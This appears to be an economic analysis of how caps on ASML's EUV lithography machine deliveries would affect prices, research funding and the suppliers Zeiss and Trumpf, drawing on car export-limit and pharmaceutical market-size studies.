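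The average price of an imported Japanese car rose from about $5,150 in 1980 to about $8,050 in 1985. In their textbook *International Economics*, Feenstra and Alan Taylor attribute about $1,650 of the increase, more than half, to better cars and $1,100 to the export limit.

In *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (1999), Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes estimated the limit's effect on prices and profits. They modelled the American car market using data on the cars sold between 1971 and 1990, and calculated what would have happened without the limit. The limit had little effect on prices in the early years, when a recession was holding down demand, but clearly raised them in the later 1980s, which is later than Feenstra's figures suggest. American carmakers gained about $10bn in profit over the period and consumers lost about $13bn. Japanese carmakers' profits changed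 comparatively little, because lost sales offset their higher margins.

ASML would have less to gain from a cap than the Japanese carmakers had from theirs. If Toyota, Honda or Nissan raised prices alone, it risked losing buyers to the others. The export limit kept all of them from expanding, which made it easier for them all to charge more. ASML has no rival in EUV, so it could already sell fewer machines at higher prices if that earned more, but it is trying to expand output by 30% two years in a row. A cap could still help it raise prices that it has kept down to protect its customer relationships, since customers could blame a government for the shortage.

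The buyers also differ, since millions of American households bought cars and could choose a domestic model instead, while ASML negotiates with a handful of chipmakers that have no other source of EUV machines. Each chipmaker would fear losing its allocation to a competitor, which would strengthen ASML's position. But a large customer can put pressure on ASML by postponing its move to High-NA or getting more out of the scanners it already has. The car studies are therefore good evidence that sellers upgrade their products under a unit cap, but much weaker evidence of what ASML could charge.

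### Faster machines under a unit cap

ASML's machines are getting faster even without a cap. According to Webull, Dassen expects the 30% more machines planned for 2027 to add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries, which would make the average new machine 11–12% faster. This is mainly because ASML is selling the last of its older D model in 2026. In 2027 it will deliver mostly the 230-wafer NXE:3800E and small numbers of the 260-wafer NXE:3800F. If the 2027 average is just above 230, the 2026 average is about 210.

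The next table shows how much capacity chipmakers could add each year if deliveries were frozen at 65 machines and ASML moved to faster models. It also shows what ASML would earn from those machines if prices rose in proportion to throughput. The last row uses the NXE:4200 series, which Hartware reports is expected to process more than 300 wafers an hour.

| Machines delivered | Wafers per hour added by 65 machines | Price of each machine | Revenue from 65 machines |
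|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 mix, 210 wafers an hour | 13,650 | €240m | €15.6bn |
| All NXE:3800E, 230 | 14,950 | €263m | €17.1bn |
| All NXE:3800F, 260 | 16,900 | €297m | €19.3bn |
| NXE:4200 series, 300 | 19,500 | €343m | €22.3bn |

With the NXE:3800F alone, the capacity added each year and ASML's revenue from these machines would both be 24% higher than in 2026. The next series would raise both by 43%. Prices may not rise exactly in proportion to throughput, and the gains would arrive gradually because it would take some time before every machine delivered was the newest model.

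A further 10% increase would raise the price of the NXE:3800F to €327m. At that price, ASML would earn €14.4bn from 44 machines, only €1.2bn less than its low-NA revenue in 2026. If it delivered machines at half the 2026 rate, it would earn €10.6bn, which is €5.0bn less than in 2026.

These comparisons with 2026 understate the effect of a unit cap, because ASML would sell the faster machines without a cap too. Selling 110 of them at €327m each would bring in €36bn in 2028. A freeze at 65 would then reduce ASML's revenue by €14.7bn a year compared with its plan, rather than by €10.8bn at today's price, because each undelivered machine would have sold for more.

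Upgrades would raise capacity without adding machines. Speeding up each of the 314 existing scanners by ten wafers an hour would add as much capacity as nearly 14 new NXE:3800E machines. Even if deliveries returned to the 2025 rate, the capacity added each year might not fall. If all 44 new machines were the 260-wafer-an-hour model, ASML could match 2026's added capacity by also speeding up 221 older scanners by ten wafers an hour.

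Fouquet said in July that customers already want as many upgrades and fast machines as they can get. ASML (2026) explained that much of the upgrade business is now software, which takes little machine time to install. Upgrades are therefore quick to deliver and hard for an inspector to notice. But they can substitute for new machines only to a limited extent, because a scanner can gain from each improvement only once.

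A unit cap would also favour High-NA machines, but only for some layers. Where one High-NA exposure replaces two low-NA exposures, a High-NA machine processing 175 wafers an hour is equivalent to 350 low-NA exposures an hour, so it makes better use of a delivery slot than an NXE:3800F. On a layer that needs only one low-NA exposure, the NXE:3800F processes more wafers an hour. The two machines break even when each High-NA exposure replaces about 1.5 low-NA exposures.

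Customers could not switch quickly to High-NA machines. ASML expected to sell only four or five of them in 2026. Intel already uses the technology in production, but Samsung plans to start in 2028 and TSMC around 2030. According to Hartware, chipmakers also have to change their masks, light-sensitive films, measuring equipment and design rules, among other things, and much of this is not ready for production. The shift might help ASML's profit less than its revenue, since High-NA machines lowered its gross margin in 2025.

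### What a throughput cap would change

If negotiators capped the throughput ASML could add in a year at 13,650 wafers per hour, the amount added by the 2026 deliveries, ASML could deliver 59 NXE:3800E machines, 52 of the F model or 45 that expose 300 wafers an hour. Adding ten wafers an hour to each of the 314 existing scanners would use 3,140 of the allowance and leave room for only 40 new F machines that year.

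A starting limit of 15,000, based on the published speed of the NXE:3800E, would allow 10% more new capacity than in 2026, because ASML was still selling slower machines that year.

The cap would also remove most of ASML's reward for making faster machines. If prices were proportional to throughput, ASML would earn about €15.6bn from its allowance whether it delivered 65 slower machines or 45 fast ones. A faster model could still raise profit if it cost less to build per wafer of capacity, and customers would save floor space. But it would no longer increase ASML's revenue, which is the main way the company has made money from faster machines.

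ASML would have more reason to improve whatever the cap did not count. It could charge for better alignment and image quality, which customers have so far received largely for free. It could also make machines more reliable. A scanner that runs 88% of the time instead of 80% prints 10% more wafers at the same hourly speed. Chipmakers could get a similar gain by using films that need less light, which shorten each exposure. Inspectors would have to count the wafers exposed to close these gaps, which would require continuous access to production records.

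High-NA machines would gain more from a throughput cap than from a unit cap. Low-NA and High-NA exposures would use the same amount of the allowance, so on a layer where one High-NA exposure replaces two, a High-NA machine would do twice as much work per unit of allowance. Under a unit cap, its advantage over the NXE:3800F on the same layer would be only about 35%. Regulators could cancel the advantage by counting each High-NA exposure as two, but this would penalise the machine on layers where it replaces only one. Without that weighting, a cap on wafers per hour would discourage ASML from making its current machines faster and encourage customers to move to the next generation.

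## How new lithography generations are paid for

ASML could keep up its research spending under every cap considered here, even a full stop to EUV deliveries. It earns far more than it spends on research and pays most of its profit to shareholders, so a loss of revenue would first reduce those payouts. A lasting cap would more likely slow new lithography by making it less profitable to develop. A new generation takes more than ten years and billions of euros to develop, and ASML recovers that money only if it sells enough machines.

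### What EUV cost to develop

Governments and chipmakers paid for much of the early work on EUV. Researchers in Japan projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, and the US Department of Energy later funded research at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. Chipmakers including Intel then formed a consortium, EUV LLC, which contracted the laboratories to speed up development.

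ASML started its own EUV programme in 1997, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by the company. It formed a European consortium in 1998 with Zeiss, the German company that makes its optics, and began working with EUV LLC in 1999. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, a pre-production machine in 2010 and the first production model in 2013. The first product with EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, came out in 2019. Jos Benschop, who set up ASML's programme, had predicted volume production for 2006.

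The light source caused much of the delay. According to ASML (2012), the machines at customers' sites exposed at most seven wafers an hour in October 2012, and the company was aiming for 69 by 2014. ASML eventually reached 125 with a much stronger source, and customers began to invest heavily in EUV in 2018.

ASML's *EUV lithography systems* puts the company's spending on EUV research at more than €6bn over 17 years, or about €350m a year. ASML now spends €4.7bn a year on research of all kinds, enough to cover the €6bn in about 15 months, ignoring inflation. This budget has nearly tripled from €1.6bn in 2018 (ASML).

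### How customers helped to pay

In 2012 ASML asked its largest customers to buy shares in the company and contribute to its research, and three chipmakers did. ASML wanted to speed up EUV and develop machines for 450 mm wafers, which would have replaced the 300 mm wafers that advanced factories use.

| Customer | Stake in ASML | Price of the stake | Research funding over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
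| Intel | 15% | about €2.5bn | €829m |
| TSMC | 5% | €838m | €276m |
| Samsung | 3% | €503m | €276m |
| Total | 23% | €3.85bn | €1.38bn |

These figures come from three ASML announcements in 2012, one on Intel, one on TSMC, and one on Samsung and the totals. The price given for Intel's stake is the total minus the prices of the other two stakes.

Only the money in the last column paid for research. ASML passed the €3.85bn from the share sale to its other shareholders. Intel reserved €553m of its research money for 450 mm wafers, which the industry never adopted. That left at most about €0.83bn of the customers' money for EUV, and probably less, because TSMC's contribution covered both EUV and 450 mm wafers.

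The three chipmakers received no exclusive rights to the results, which ASML's chief executive at the time, Eric Meurice, said would be available to every chipmaker. The three companies' shares carried no votes except in extraordinary circumstances. Intel also committed to ordering EUV and 450 mm machines in advance, which gave ASML some assurance of a buyer. Advance orders would give less assurance under a cap, because ASML might not be allowed to deliver a machine that a chipmaker had promised to buy.

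### Two investments in suppliers

In October 2012 ASML agreed to buy Cymer, the American company developing the EUV light source, for €1.95bn. ASML (2012) told investors that the customer programme made the purchase easier. The deal closed in May 2013, and Cymer's owners received $20 in cash and 1.1502 ASML shares for each Cymer share (ASML, 2013). ASML paid most of the price by issuing about 36.5 million shares, which implies a cash payment of roughly $635m. Only part of the price counts as a cost of EUV, because Cymer also had a profitable business in DUV light sources.

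ASML helped finance the new optics that High-NA required. In November 2016 it agreed to pay €1bn for 24.9% of Carl Zeiss SMT, Zeiss's semiconductor business. It also promised about €220m for the unit's research and about €540m for its equipment and other supply-chain investments over six years (ASML, 2016). In return, Zeiss would take these contributions into account when it set the price of the new optics.

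ASML funded this investment with its own cash and by extending a pause in its share buybacks. Three weeks later, it also issued a €750m bond, due in 2027, partly to pay for the Zeiss stake (ASML, 2016). It could use all three options under a cap, though lenders would want to know how many High-NA or later machines it could sell.

### What ASML is developing now

Intel already uses High-NA machines in volume production for some layers of its Panther Lake laptop processors. According to ASML (2026), Intel has processed more than a million wafers on them, including wafers for tests and research. In September, ASML (2026) announced that Samsung would start using High-NA machines by 2028 to mass-produce DRAM, the main working memory of computers. Reuters reports that SK Hynix also plans to start in 2028, and that Micron has ordered machines but not set a date.

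TSMC plans to start using High-NA machines in 2030. It had long doubted that they were worth their price, and according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, it decided to make its next two generations of chips without them. Low-NA machines can print equally fine patterns in two exposures, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that this may cost less than a single High-NA exposure.

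These dates are plans, and earlier ones slipped. In 2022 ASML expected chipmakers to use High-NA in mass production in 2025.

High-NA machines also print only half the area per exposure that low-NA machines do from a standard 6-inch mask. A chipmaker must either fit its design into the smaller area or print a large chip in two halves and join them, which is called stitching. Stitching slows the current High-NA model from 175 wafers an hour to 135, according to Tom's Hardware. Many AI processors are very large, so the limit affects the chips that AI companies want most. ASML and its customers hope to remove it with larger masks.

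In September 2026 ASML and TSMC launched an industry initiative to introduce 12-inch masks, which would make stitching unnecessary. Samsung has joined, Intel has promoted larger masks for more than three years, and SK Hynix is considering joining (Euronext). ASML (2026) targets a pilot line in 2031 and use in production in 2033. The larger masks could raise chip output on High-NA machines by 40%, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

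Mask makers, materials suppliers and developers of design software will have to invest in the new mask format. Their return depends on how many High-NA machines chipmakers install. A cap could therefore delay the masks even if ASML fully funded its own part of the project.

ASML is studying hyper-NA, a successor to High-NA with a numerical aperture of 0.75 or possibly 0.85. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm TrendForce estimates a price of about $720m per machine, nearly twice that of a High-NA machine. The Rayleigh formula implies that an NA of 0.75 would make features 27% smaller than High-NA does, compared with the 40% reduction from low-NA to High-NA. Polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, would weaken the contrast of the image at such wide angles, and correcting this would reduce the amount of light available. Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV* places hyper-NA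 after a generation of chips expected around 2033.

ASML has not decided to build a hyper-NA machine. *ASML teases detail of hyper-NA EUV optics* (van Gerven, 2025) quotes Fouquet as telling investors, "When our customers need it, and when the business case makes sense, we'll move." ASML wants all its EUV machines to share a common platform early in the next decade, and its Low-NA and High-NA machines already have some parts in common. The more parts the machines share, the more of hyper-NA's development cost ASML can recover from other machines.

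### Could ASML still afford its research?

ASML pays for research out of gross profit, which was €17.3bn in 2025. It spent 27% of that on research. Net income was €9.6bn, and most of that went to shareholders.

The table applies the four caps to the higher profits expected for 2026. It keeps quarterly research and administration costs at ASML's first-quarter forecasts of €1.2bn and €0.3bn, for a combined €6.0bn over the full year. It uses ASML's expected tax rate of about 17% and leaves machine prices and the rest of the business unchanged.

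| Cap | Gross profit | Profit after research and administration | Profit after tax | Research as a share of gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at the 2026 rate | €24.9bn | €18.9bn | €15.7bn | 19% |
| Return to the 2025 rate | €21.3–22.1bn | €15.3–16.1bn | €12.7–13.4bn | 22–23% |
| Cut to half the 2026 rate | €19.4–20.5bn | €13.4–14.5bn | €11.1–12.0bn | 23–25% |
| Full stop | €13.0–15.5bn | €7.0–9.5bn | €5.8–7.9bn | 31–37% |

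If a cap halved EUV deliveries, ASML would still earn more after tax than in 2025 and spend a smaller share of its gross profit on research. Profit would fall below the €8.5bn that shareholders received in 2025 only if deliveries stopped entirely. Even then, ASML could pay shareholders about twice the roughly €3.0bn it paid them in 2024.

If EUV deliveries stopped, ASML's other sales would probably fall too. However, the company could lose at least another €10bn of its remaining €27.7bn in sales and still cover its research and administration. Shareholders could absorb the whole loss up to that point. Beyond it, ASML would have to borrow, use its savings or cut costs.

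The first year of a full stop could be harder than these figures suggest, because refunds and other one-off costs could leave ASML short of cash even though it could afford its research in the long run.

Research spending has not closely followed profit in recent years. In 2025 gross profit rose by €2.8bn and research spending by €0.4bn, while payments to shareholders rose by about €5.5bn. ASML could probably have spent much more on research if it had seen enough good uses for the money. A moderate fall in profit therefore need not lead to a similar fall in research spending.

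ASML could easily afford to develop a new generation under a permanent cap, but its shareholders might resist. They have accepted large research budgets in a company that expects to grow, and they could question spending €4.7bn a year to develop machines for a market that cannot expand. ASML could then decide against a new generation.

### Why the number of machines matters

ASML incurs most of the cost of a new lithography generation before it sells the first machine, and that amount is the same whether it later sells 50 machines or 400. The more machines it sells, the less of that cost each sale has to cover.

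Suppose a generation costs €6bn to develop, close to the figure ASML gives for its EUV research. The table's second column divides this by the number of machines sold. The third assumes that ASML spends the money ten years before the average sale and wants a return of 10% a year, which raises the amount it must recover to €15.6bn.

| Machines sold over the generation's lifetime | Development cost per machine | Cost per machine with a 10% yearly return |
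|---|---|---|
| 50 | €120m | €311m |
| 100 | €60m | €156m |
| 200 | €30m | €78m |
| 400 | €15m | €39m |

If each machine sold for €350m and half of that was gross profit, ASML would need to sell about 90 to earn the return it wanted. That would take between four and five years at 20 machines a year, the rate ASML once planned to reach with High-NA by 2028, and 18 years at five a year.

Low-NA EUV has easily passed this test. Spread over the 340 EUV machines that ASML had built by mid-2026, €6bn comes to about €18m per machine, before any return on the investment. The amount would be higher if it included the price of Cymer and the research that customers and governments paid for.

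A cap would have little effect on the decision to develop High-NA, because ASML has already spent most of the development money. Selling fewer machines would not recover that money, so ASML would keep offering High-NA machines as long as each one sold for more than it cost to build. A cap could have more effect on Hyper-NA, because ASML can still decide not to fund its development.

A cap that counted every EUV machine would also reduce ASML's gain from each hyper-NA machine. Suppose ASML earned €300m in gross profit on each one, about half the estimated price. Without a cap, it might be able to sell that machine in addition to its others. Under the cap, each hyper-NA machine would replace another, perhaps a High-NA machine that would have earned €175m. ASML would then gain only €125m per hyper-NA machine and would need to sell about 125 of them, instead of 52, to recover its €15.6bn. This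 overstates the difference somewhat, because some customers would buy hyper-NA machines instead of older models even without a cap.

How long people expect the cap to last may matter more than how strict it is. Hyper-NA machines would earn little before the mid-2030s, so a freeze in 2027 and 2028 would affect few or none of the sales ASML expected from them, if it believed that governments would lift the freeze on time. A milder cap with no end date could do more harm to hyper-NA development. Even a short cap might make ASML hesitate, since governments that had imposed one limit could impose another.

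### Evidence from the drug industry

Drug companies face a similar decision, because they too must pay for long, expensive research before they can sell a new drug. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) examines how market size affects that research.

Comparing drug sales with the number of new drugs cannot show whether larger markets lead to more new drugs, because a successful new drug itself increases sales. Acemoglu and Linn therefore used changes in the age of the American population, which drug companies could not influence. As the baby boomers grew older, the market shrank for drugs used mostly by young people and grew for those used by middle-aged people. Acemoglu and Linn compared these changes in market size with the drugs that entered the US market between 1970 and 2000, and found that a 1% larger potential market led to about 4–6% more new drugs.

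Pierre Dubois and colleagues later found a much weaker effect. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), they estimated that a 1% larger market leads to about 0.23% more new drugs. If lithography followed this estimate, a freeze at 65 machines instead of 110 would reduce innovation by about 11%. The lower end of Acemoglu and Linn's range implies a reduction of almost 90%. These estimates are too far apart to give a useful forecast for ASML, but both studies support the view that companies develop more when they expect to sell more.

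ASML is also likely to behave differently from drug companies. Many companies can enter the market for a type of drug, and part of the effect of market size comes from more of them doing so when the market grows. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and decides on one large project at a time, so its output of new generations cannot rise or fall by a few per cent. It might cancel hyper-NA, postpone it by several years or go ahead as planned.

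Drug companies' research decisions respond to the money they expect to earn as well as the number of patients. If ASML collected enough of the scarcity rent to keep its EUV income steady, the drug studies would therefore give little reason to expect its research to decline.

### Better machines as the only route to growth

A cap on deliveries could even encourage innovation, because ASML could then increase its revenue from selling EUV machines only by charging more for each one. Customers are more willing to pay a higher price for a better machine. Engineers who now help factories and suppliers raise output could work on new models instead.

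Customers would also have a stronger reason to want those models. TSMC can postpone High-NA because it can expose a layer twice on low-NA machines. If a cap made low-NA machines scarce, each additional exposure would cost more, and High-NA would become attractive sooner. Larger masks would become more valuable too, because they would let chipmakers make more chips with the same number of High-NA machines.

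However, a cap would not necessarily make an improvement worth more to ASML. If a machine's price rises in proportion to its speed, a model that is 10% faster raises income from new machines by 10%. At today's price of €240m, that would be worth about €2.6bn a year if ASML sold the 110 low-NA machines in its plan for 2028. It would be worth €1.6bn if deliveries were frozen at 65, €1.1bn if they returned to 44 and €0.8bn if they fell by half.

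Scarcity could close that gap only if it raised the price of a machine to €406m, the price at which 65 deliveries a year would match the revenue in the 2028 plan. Below that price, an improvement would earn ASML less than it would without a cap.

Smaller improvements would probably still be worth making. Even €0.8bn a year is a large reward for a faster model, though ASML does not publish what a single model costs to develop. The company could also sell many of the same improvements as upgrades, which a unit cap would not limit. In 2025 it spent part of its research budget on making customers' existing EUV machines faster and more reliable.

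ASML plans such improvements well into the 2030s. Tom's Hardware lists low-NA models that would expose 300 wafers an hour around 2030 and 330 around 2032, followed by a design for at least 400. Raising throughput costs less than developing hyper-NA, takes less time and builds on machines ASML already sells, so a unit cap would favour it. A throughput cap would favour hyper-NA instead.

### Learning from machines in use

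ASML cannot finish a new generation of lithography in its own laboratories. It shipped the first pre-production EUV machine in 2010, and customers first sold products made with the technology nine years later. Benschop explains in Hofman's account that chipmakers needed one or two generations of chips to learn how to use the machines fully. They also had to improve the masks, the light-sensitive film and the design software, and a change in one affected the others.

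This work requires many wafers. By October 2012, two years after the first shipment, ASML's six pre-production machines had exposed just over 23,000 wafers at customers' sites. High-NA development is moving faster. According to ASML, customers had run more than 400,000 wafers by the end of 2025, and several said the technology was more mature than low-NA had been at the same stage.

A freeze would only slightly reduce what ASML learns from low-NA machines. About 480 EUV machines would be in use at the end of 2028, compared with 545 under ASML's July plan. Both figures assume that ASML delivers about 35 more machines in the second half of 2026 and that customers retire none. The machines lost to the freeze would be among the newest, but engineers would still have hundreds to learn from.

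There are far fewer High-NA machines. If all EUV deliveries stopped at the start of 2027, customers would have about ten in total, including two that ASML booked in 2024. Intel could keep using its machines in production, and others could continue their experiments, but Samsung and SK Hynix would have too few for mass production in 2028. ASML would have the money to improve High-NA but very little evidence of how it performed in customers' factories.

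## What a cap would do to Zeiss, Trumpf and other suppliers

A cap would probably hurt some of ASML's suppliers more than ASML. These suppliers have built factories and trained staff to make EUV parts that they cannot sell to anyone else, and they earn much less than ASML from machines already in use. Zeiss, which makes the optics, has the most at stake because its semiconductor unit brings in over two-fifths of the group's sales. Trumpf, which makes the laser, depends less on EUV, and its EUV sales recently fell sharply.

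### From tin droplet to wafer

Trumpf, a family-owned German maker of machine tools and lasers, supplies the carbon dioxide laser in an EUV machine. The laser hits about 50,000 tin droplets a second, first with a weak pulse that flattens each droplet and then with a much stronger one that turns it into plasma. ASML's Cymer unit in San Diego develops and builds the light source, including the part that produces the droplets.

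Zeiss makes the mirrors that carry the light to the mask and then to the wafer. They are coated with many very thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, but each mirror still absorbs about 30% of the light. After ten reflections less than 3% is left, so a small loss in mirror quality greatly reduces a chipmaker's output. Other companies make the frames and modules that hold and move everything. One of the largest is VDL, an industrial group from Eindhoven.

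| Part | Maker | Specific to EUV? | Other source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors and illumination optics | Zeiss | Yes, DUV machines mainly use lenses | None |
| Drive laser | Trumpf | Yes | None in use |
| Tin-droplet light source | ASML's Cymer unit | Yes | None in use |
| Frames and modules | VDL and others | Partly | Possible, after lengthy testing |

ASML has warned investors for years that it gets its main optical parts from Zeiss alone and that Zeiss can make only limited numbers of them. Trumpf calls its partnership with ASML "close and exclusive" in an announcement carried by Photonics Online, *ASML Honors TRUMPF For New EUV Laser* (2025). ASML has 5,100 suppliers, but that number gives it little protection when a machine needs parts that only one company makes.

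ASML would bear part of its suppliers' losses. It owns Cymer, which makes light sources, so it would bear the full cost of an idle factory there. It also owns 24.9% of Zeiss's semiconductor unit, so it would bear about a quarter of any fall in that unit's profit.

### How much Zeiss and Trumpf depend on EUV

The table gives each company's latest available annual figures for the relevant business. Zeiss's financial year ends in September and Trumpf's in June. The Zeiss figures come from its *Annual Report 2024/25*. Trumpf's EUV sales come from a company results release, and its group figures come from its annual report, the *Geschäftsbericht 2024/25*.

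| | Zeiss, semiconductor unit | Trumpf, EUV business |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in 2024/25 | €5,055m | €724m |
| Change from the year before | +23% | −23% |
| Share of group sales | 42% | 17% |
| Staff | 9,349 | 18,303 (whole group) |
| Investment, whole group | €1,294m | €145m |

Zeiss's semiconductor unit also makes optics for DUV machines and equipment for inspecting and repairing masks, so €5.1bn overstates its EUV business. The group separately reports €4.7bn of sales to "cooperation partners". Most of this probably comes from ASML, since Zeiss attributes the 22% growth in these sales mainly to capacity expansion in the semiconductor industry, especially for EUV.

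Zeiss has spent heavily to keep up with ASML. Over three years the group invested €4.3bn in buildings and equipment, more than three times the €1.3bn it wrote off on existing ones. Not all of this went into chip optics, but the group lists next-generation EUV among the main purposes. In September 2023 Zeiss held €1.6bn more cash than debt. Two years later, after this spending and an acquisition in its medical business, its debt exceeded its cash by €0.3bn. If a cap were imposed, Zeiss would have far less financial room than ASML.

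ASML booked 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, so Trumpf's €724m in EUV sales works out at €15–16m per machine. This includes spare parts and service, so the laser itself costs less. If ASML delivered 32 machines a year instead of 65, Trumpf would lose at most about €0.5bn in annual sales. dpa-AFX's *Trumpf macht wieder Gewinn* (2026) puts the group's 2025/26 sales at €4.34bn, so the loss would be at most about 12%. Trumpf would survive this, but its EUV factory might have to close production lines.

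### What fewer machines do to the cost of the optics

Making EUV mirrors takes special polishing machines, coating equipment and vacuum chambers for measuring the surfaces, along with people who need years to learn the work. Zeiss has to pay for these whether it makes 65 sets of optics a year or 32.

Neither Zeiss nor ASML publishes the cost of a set, so the figures here are assumptions. Suppose that a set for a low-NA machine costs Zeiss €40m when it makes 65 a year, and that half of this is fixed. Zeiss then has fixed costs of €1.3bn a year and spends another €20m on each set it makes. The cost of a set is

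cost per set = €1.3bn / number of sets + €20m

Each set costs €47m if 48 are made, as many as the EUV machines ASML booked in 2025, and €61m if 32 are made, about half the 2026 rate. The table shows how the cost per set changes with the share of fixed costs.

| Fixed share of cost at 65 sets | 65 sets a year | 48 sets a year | 32 sets a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €40m | €44m | €52m |
| 50% | €40m | €47m | €61m |
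| 70% | €40m | €50m | €69m |

Whether Zeiss or ASML pays for the increase depends on their contracts. If Zeiss sold each set for €50m and could not raise the price, its yearly profit in the middle case would fall from €650m at 65 sets to €140m at 48, and at 32 it would lose €340m. It would break even at 43 or 44 sets, which is close to the number of low-NA machines that ASML booked in 2025.

That is probably too pessimistic. Zeiss as a whole had an operating margin of 13% in 2024/25, when ASML was taking optics for about that many machines, although some of the new factories were not yet adding to its costs. With a fixed share of 30%, Zeiss would still earn about €190m at 44 sets.

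If Zeiss could pass on the whole increase, ASML would pay €21m more for each set of optics in the middle case at 32 machines a year, or 9% of the price of a machine. The total would be about €660m a year, as much as if ASML still paid a fifth of the cost of every machine it did not build. ASML would also bear the cost of its own idle factories, so its lost profit would probably be towards the upper end of the range estimated earlier.

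Suppliers could suffer more in the first year than later, because ASML would use up parts it already had. If ASML keeps half a year's supply of optics, it has about 32 sets in stock at the 2026 rate. After a cut to 32 machines a year, it would need only 16 sets in stock and could build the other 16 into machines. It would then order only 16 new sets that year, so Zeiss's deliveries of optics would fall by three-quarters while ASML's deliveries of machines fell by half.

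### Why a freeze can cost as much as a cut

A freeze at 65 machines a year would keep suppliers' 2026 production lines busy, but they would lose money on the factories, equipment and staff they had added for the 85 machines planned for 2027 and the 110 planned for 2028.

Suppliers have to add capacity early. ASML delivers an advanced machine more than a year after it is ordered, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Boom treibt Chipausrüster ASML an* (2026), and suppliers have to finish their parts well before ASML ships the machine. Suppliers that have followed ASML's plan will therefore have most of their capacity for 2027 in place by January 2027, and will have already committed money to capacity for 2028.

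We can extend the example to show what this costs if we assume that Zeiss's fixed costs grow in proportion to the number of sets it can make.

| Zeiss has built capacity for | Cost per set if it sells 65 | Cost per set if it sells 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 sets a year | €40m | €61m |
| 85 sets a year | €46m | €73m |
| 110 sets a year | €54m | €89m |

If Zeiss had built capacity for 85 sets, a freeze at 65 would raise the cost of a set to €46m, nearly as much as a cut to 48 would before any expansion. If it had built capacity for 110, the same freeze would raise the cost to €54m. Governments could therefore reduce the harm to suppliers more by announcing a freeze a year or two earlier than by setting it a few machines higher.

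The assumption of proportional growth is harsh. Like ASML, suppliers may be able to get much of the extra output from existing buildings by running more shifts and speeding up processes. They could also use some of the new space for DUV optics and modules, which ASML will also need more of.

A supplier also has more ways to respond to a freeze than to a cut. Under a freeze, it can cancel equipment orders, stop hiring and leave a building unfinished. A cut affects equipment it already owns and people it already employs. It can keep skilled polishers and laser technicians on shorter hours at a loss, or let them go and risk being unable to replace them when the cap ends. Keeping them would probably be cheaper if the cap lasted two years, but would make little sense if it were permanent.

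### What happened when EUV orders fell before

Trumpf's recent accounts show that a fall in EUV demand can sharply reduce a supplier's sales. Its EUV sales were €971m in 2022/23 and €943m in 2023/24, when it was still creating jobs in the business, according to Fabricating & Metalworking's *TRUMPF Releases Figures for the Fiscal Year 2023/24* (2024). In 2024/25 they fell to €724m, a quarter below the 2022/23 level.

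ASML's deliveries moved much less. It booked sales of 53 EUV machines in 2023, 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. Trumpf's worst year ran from July 2024 to June 2025, when ASML's yearly deliveries were already recovering. ASML may have been using up lasers it had stockpiled, as in the optics example above. Changes in service sales or in the type of laser could also have contributed.

Trumpf cut group-wide investment by 52% in 2024/25, to about half its depreciation. It temporarily shortened working hours at two German sites, Ditzingen and Hettingen, and reduced its staff by 715, mainly by not replacing people who left. It had shed another 720 jobs by June 2026. EUV was only part of the reason, since it accounted for about a quarter of the group's lost sales, and machine tools, Trumpf's largest division, accounted for more.

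Trumpf's research spending fell by only 2% in 2024/25, to €519m, although group sales fell by 16%. In October 2025 the company announced that it had successfully tested a new drive laser for ASML's next generation of EUV machines, with series production due to begin in 2026. A supplier can therefore keep developing its next product when orders fall for a year or two, at least if it is part of a large group with other income.

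The recovery came sooner than Trumpf expected. In its 2024/25 annual report, Trumpf forecast that EUV orders would fall again the following year, while sales would rise slightly thanks to orders already on its books. Instead, the business "saw noticeable growth", chief executive Nicola Leibinger-Kammüller said in a later Trumpf release, because demand for chips had risen so much. Sales would have had to grow by 34% to match 2022/23, so Trumpf may have needed three years or more to return to that level.

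Zeiss had a similar but milder experience. Orders at its semiconductor unit fell by 4% in 2024/25, and Zeiss warned during the year that weaker orders across the group would reduce its revenue and profit in the second half. Group sales still rose by 9% for the year, and the semiconductor unit's sales rose by 23%, partly because it was still delivering earlier orders. Zeiss cut group investment by a fifth but added about 760 people to the semiconductor unit. The hiring turned out well, because ASML was asking for far more machines a year later.

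ASML's worst downturn was deeper than the one a cap would cause, and it ended faster. Sales fell by 46% in 2009, to €1.6bn, then rose to €4.5bn in 2010. Suppliers that had kept their staff could profit from the rebound at once.

All these downturns ended because chipmakers wanted more machines again. Under a cap, demand could be strong without producing extra orders, and suppliers and the banks lending to them would have to guess when governments might relax the cap. Past recoveries are therefore a fair guide to how suppliers would cope with a short cap whose end date they trusted, but probably understate the harm of a permanent one.

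### What would soften the blow

High-NA machines would help Zeiss most if the cap excluded them. Their mirrors are larger and harder to make, and Zeiss has already built much of the plant for them. But Zeiss writes that "various market dynamics are delaying market penetration", and High-NA could do little to replace orders lost in 2027. If the cap counted every EUV machine, each High-NA set of optics would replace a low-NA one, and Zeiss would gain only the difference in price.

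A unit cap would favour faster machines, which need more light, so Trumpf could sell fewer lasers but charge more for each. Zeiss could similarly earn more from mirrors that reflect more light or withstand more heat.

Service and upgrades would support ASML far more than its suppliers. Machines in use need replacement parts, and the mirror that collects the light wears out fastest because it faces the tin plasma. But ASML reuses 90% of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories, so it buys fewer new ones. Software upgrades need no new mirror or laser, so a supplier would benefit from them only if it had helped to develop them.

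Zeiss and Trumpf both have customers besides ASML. More than half of Zeiss's sales come from eyeglass lenses, medical equipment, microscopes and measuring machines. The three divisions that sell these products could keep the group solvent, but two of them shrank in 2024/25, and they have little use for equipment that polishes EUV mirrors. Trumpf is better placed. Its group orders rose 6.6% in 2025/26, dpa-AFX reports, and it expects sales to grow by a low double-digit percentage in the current year. Some of its laser engineers could move to other products.

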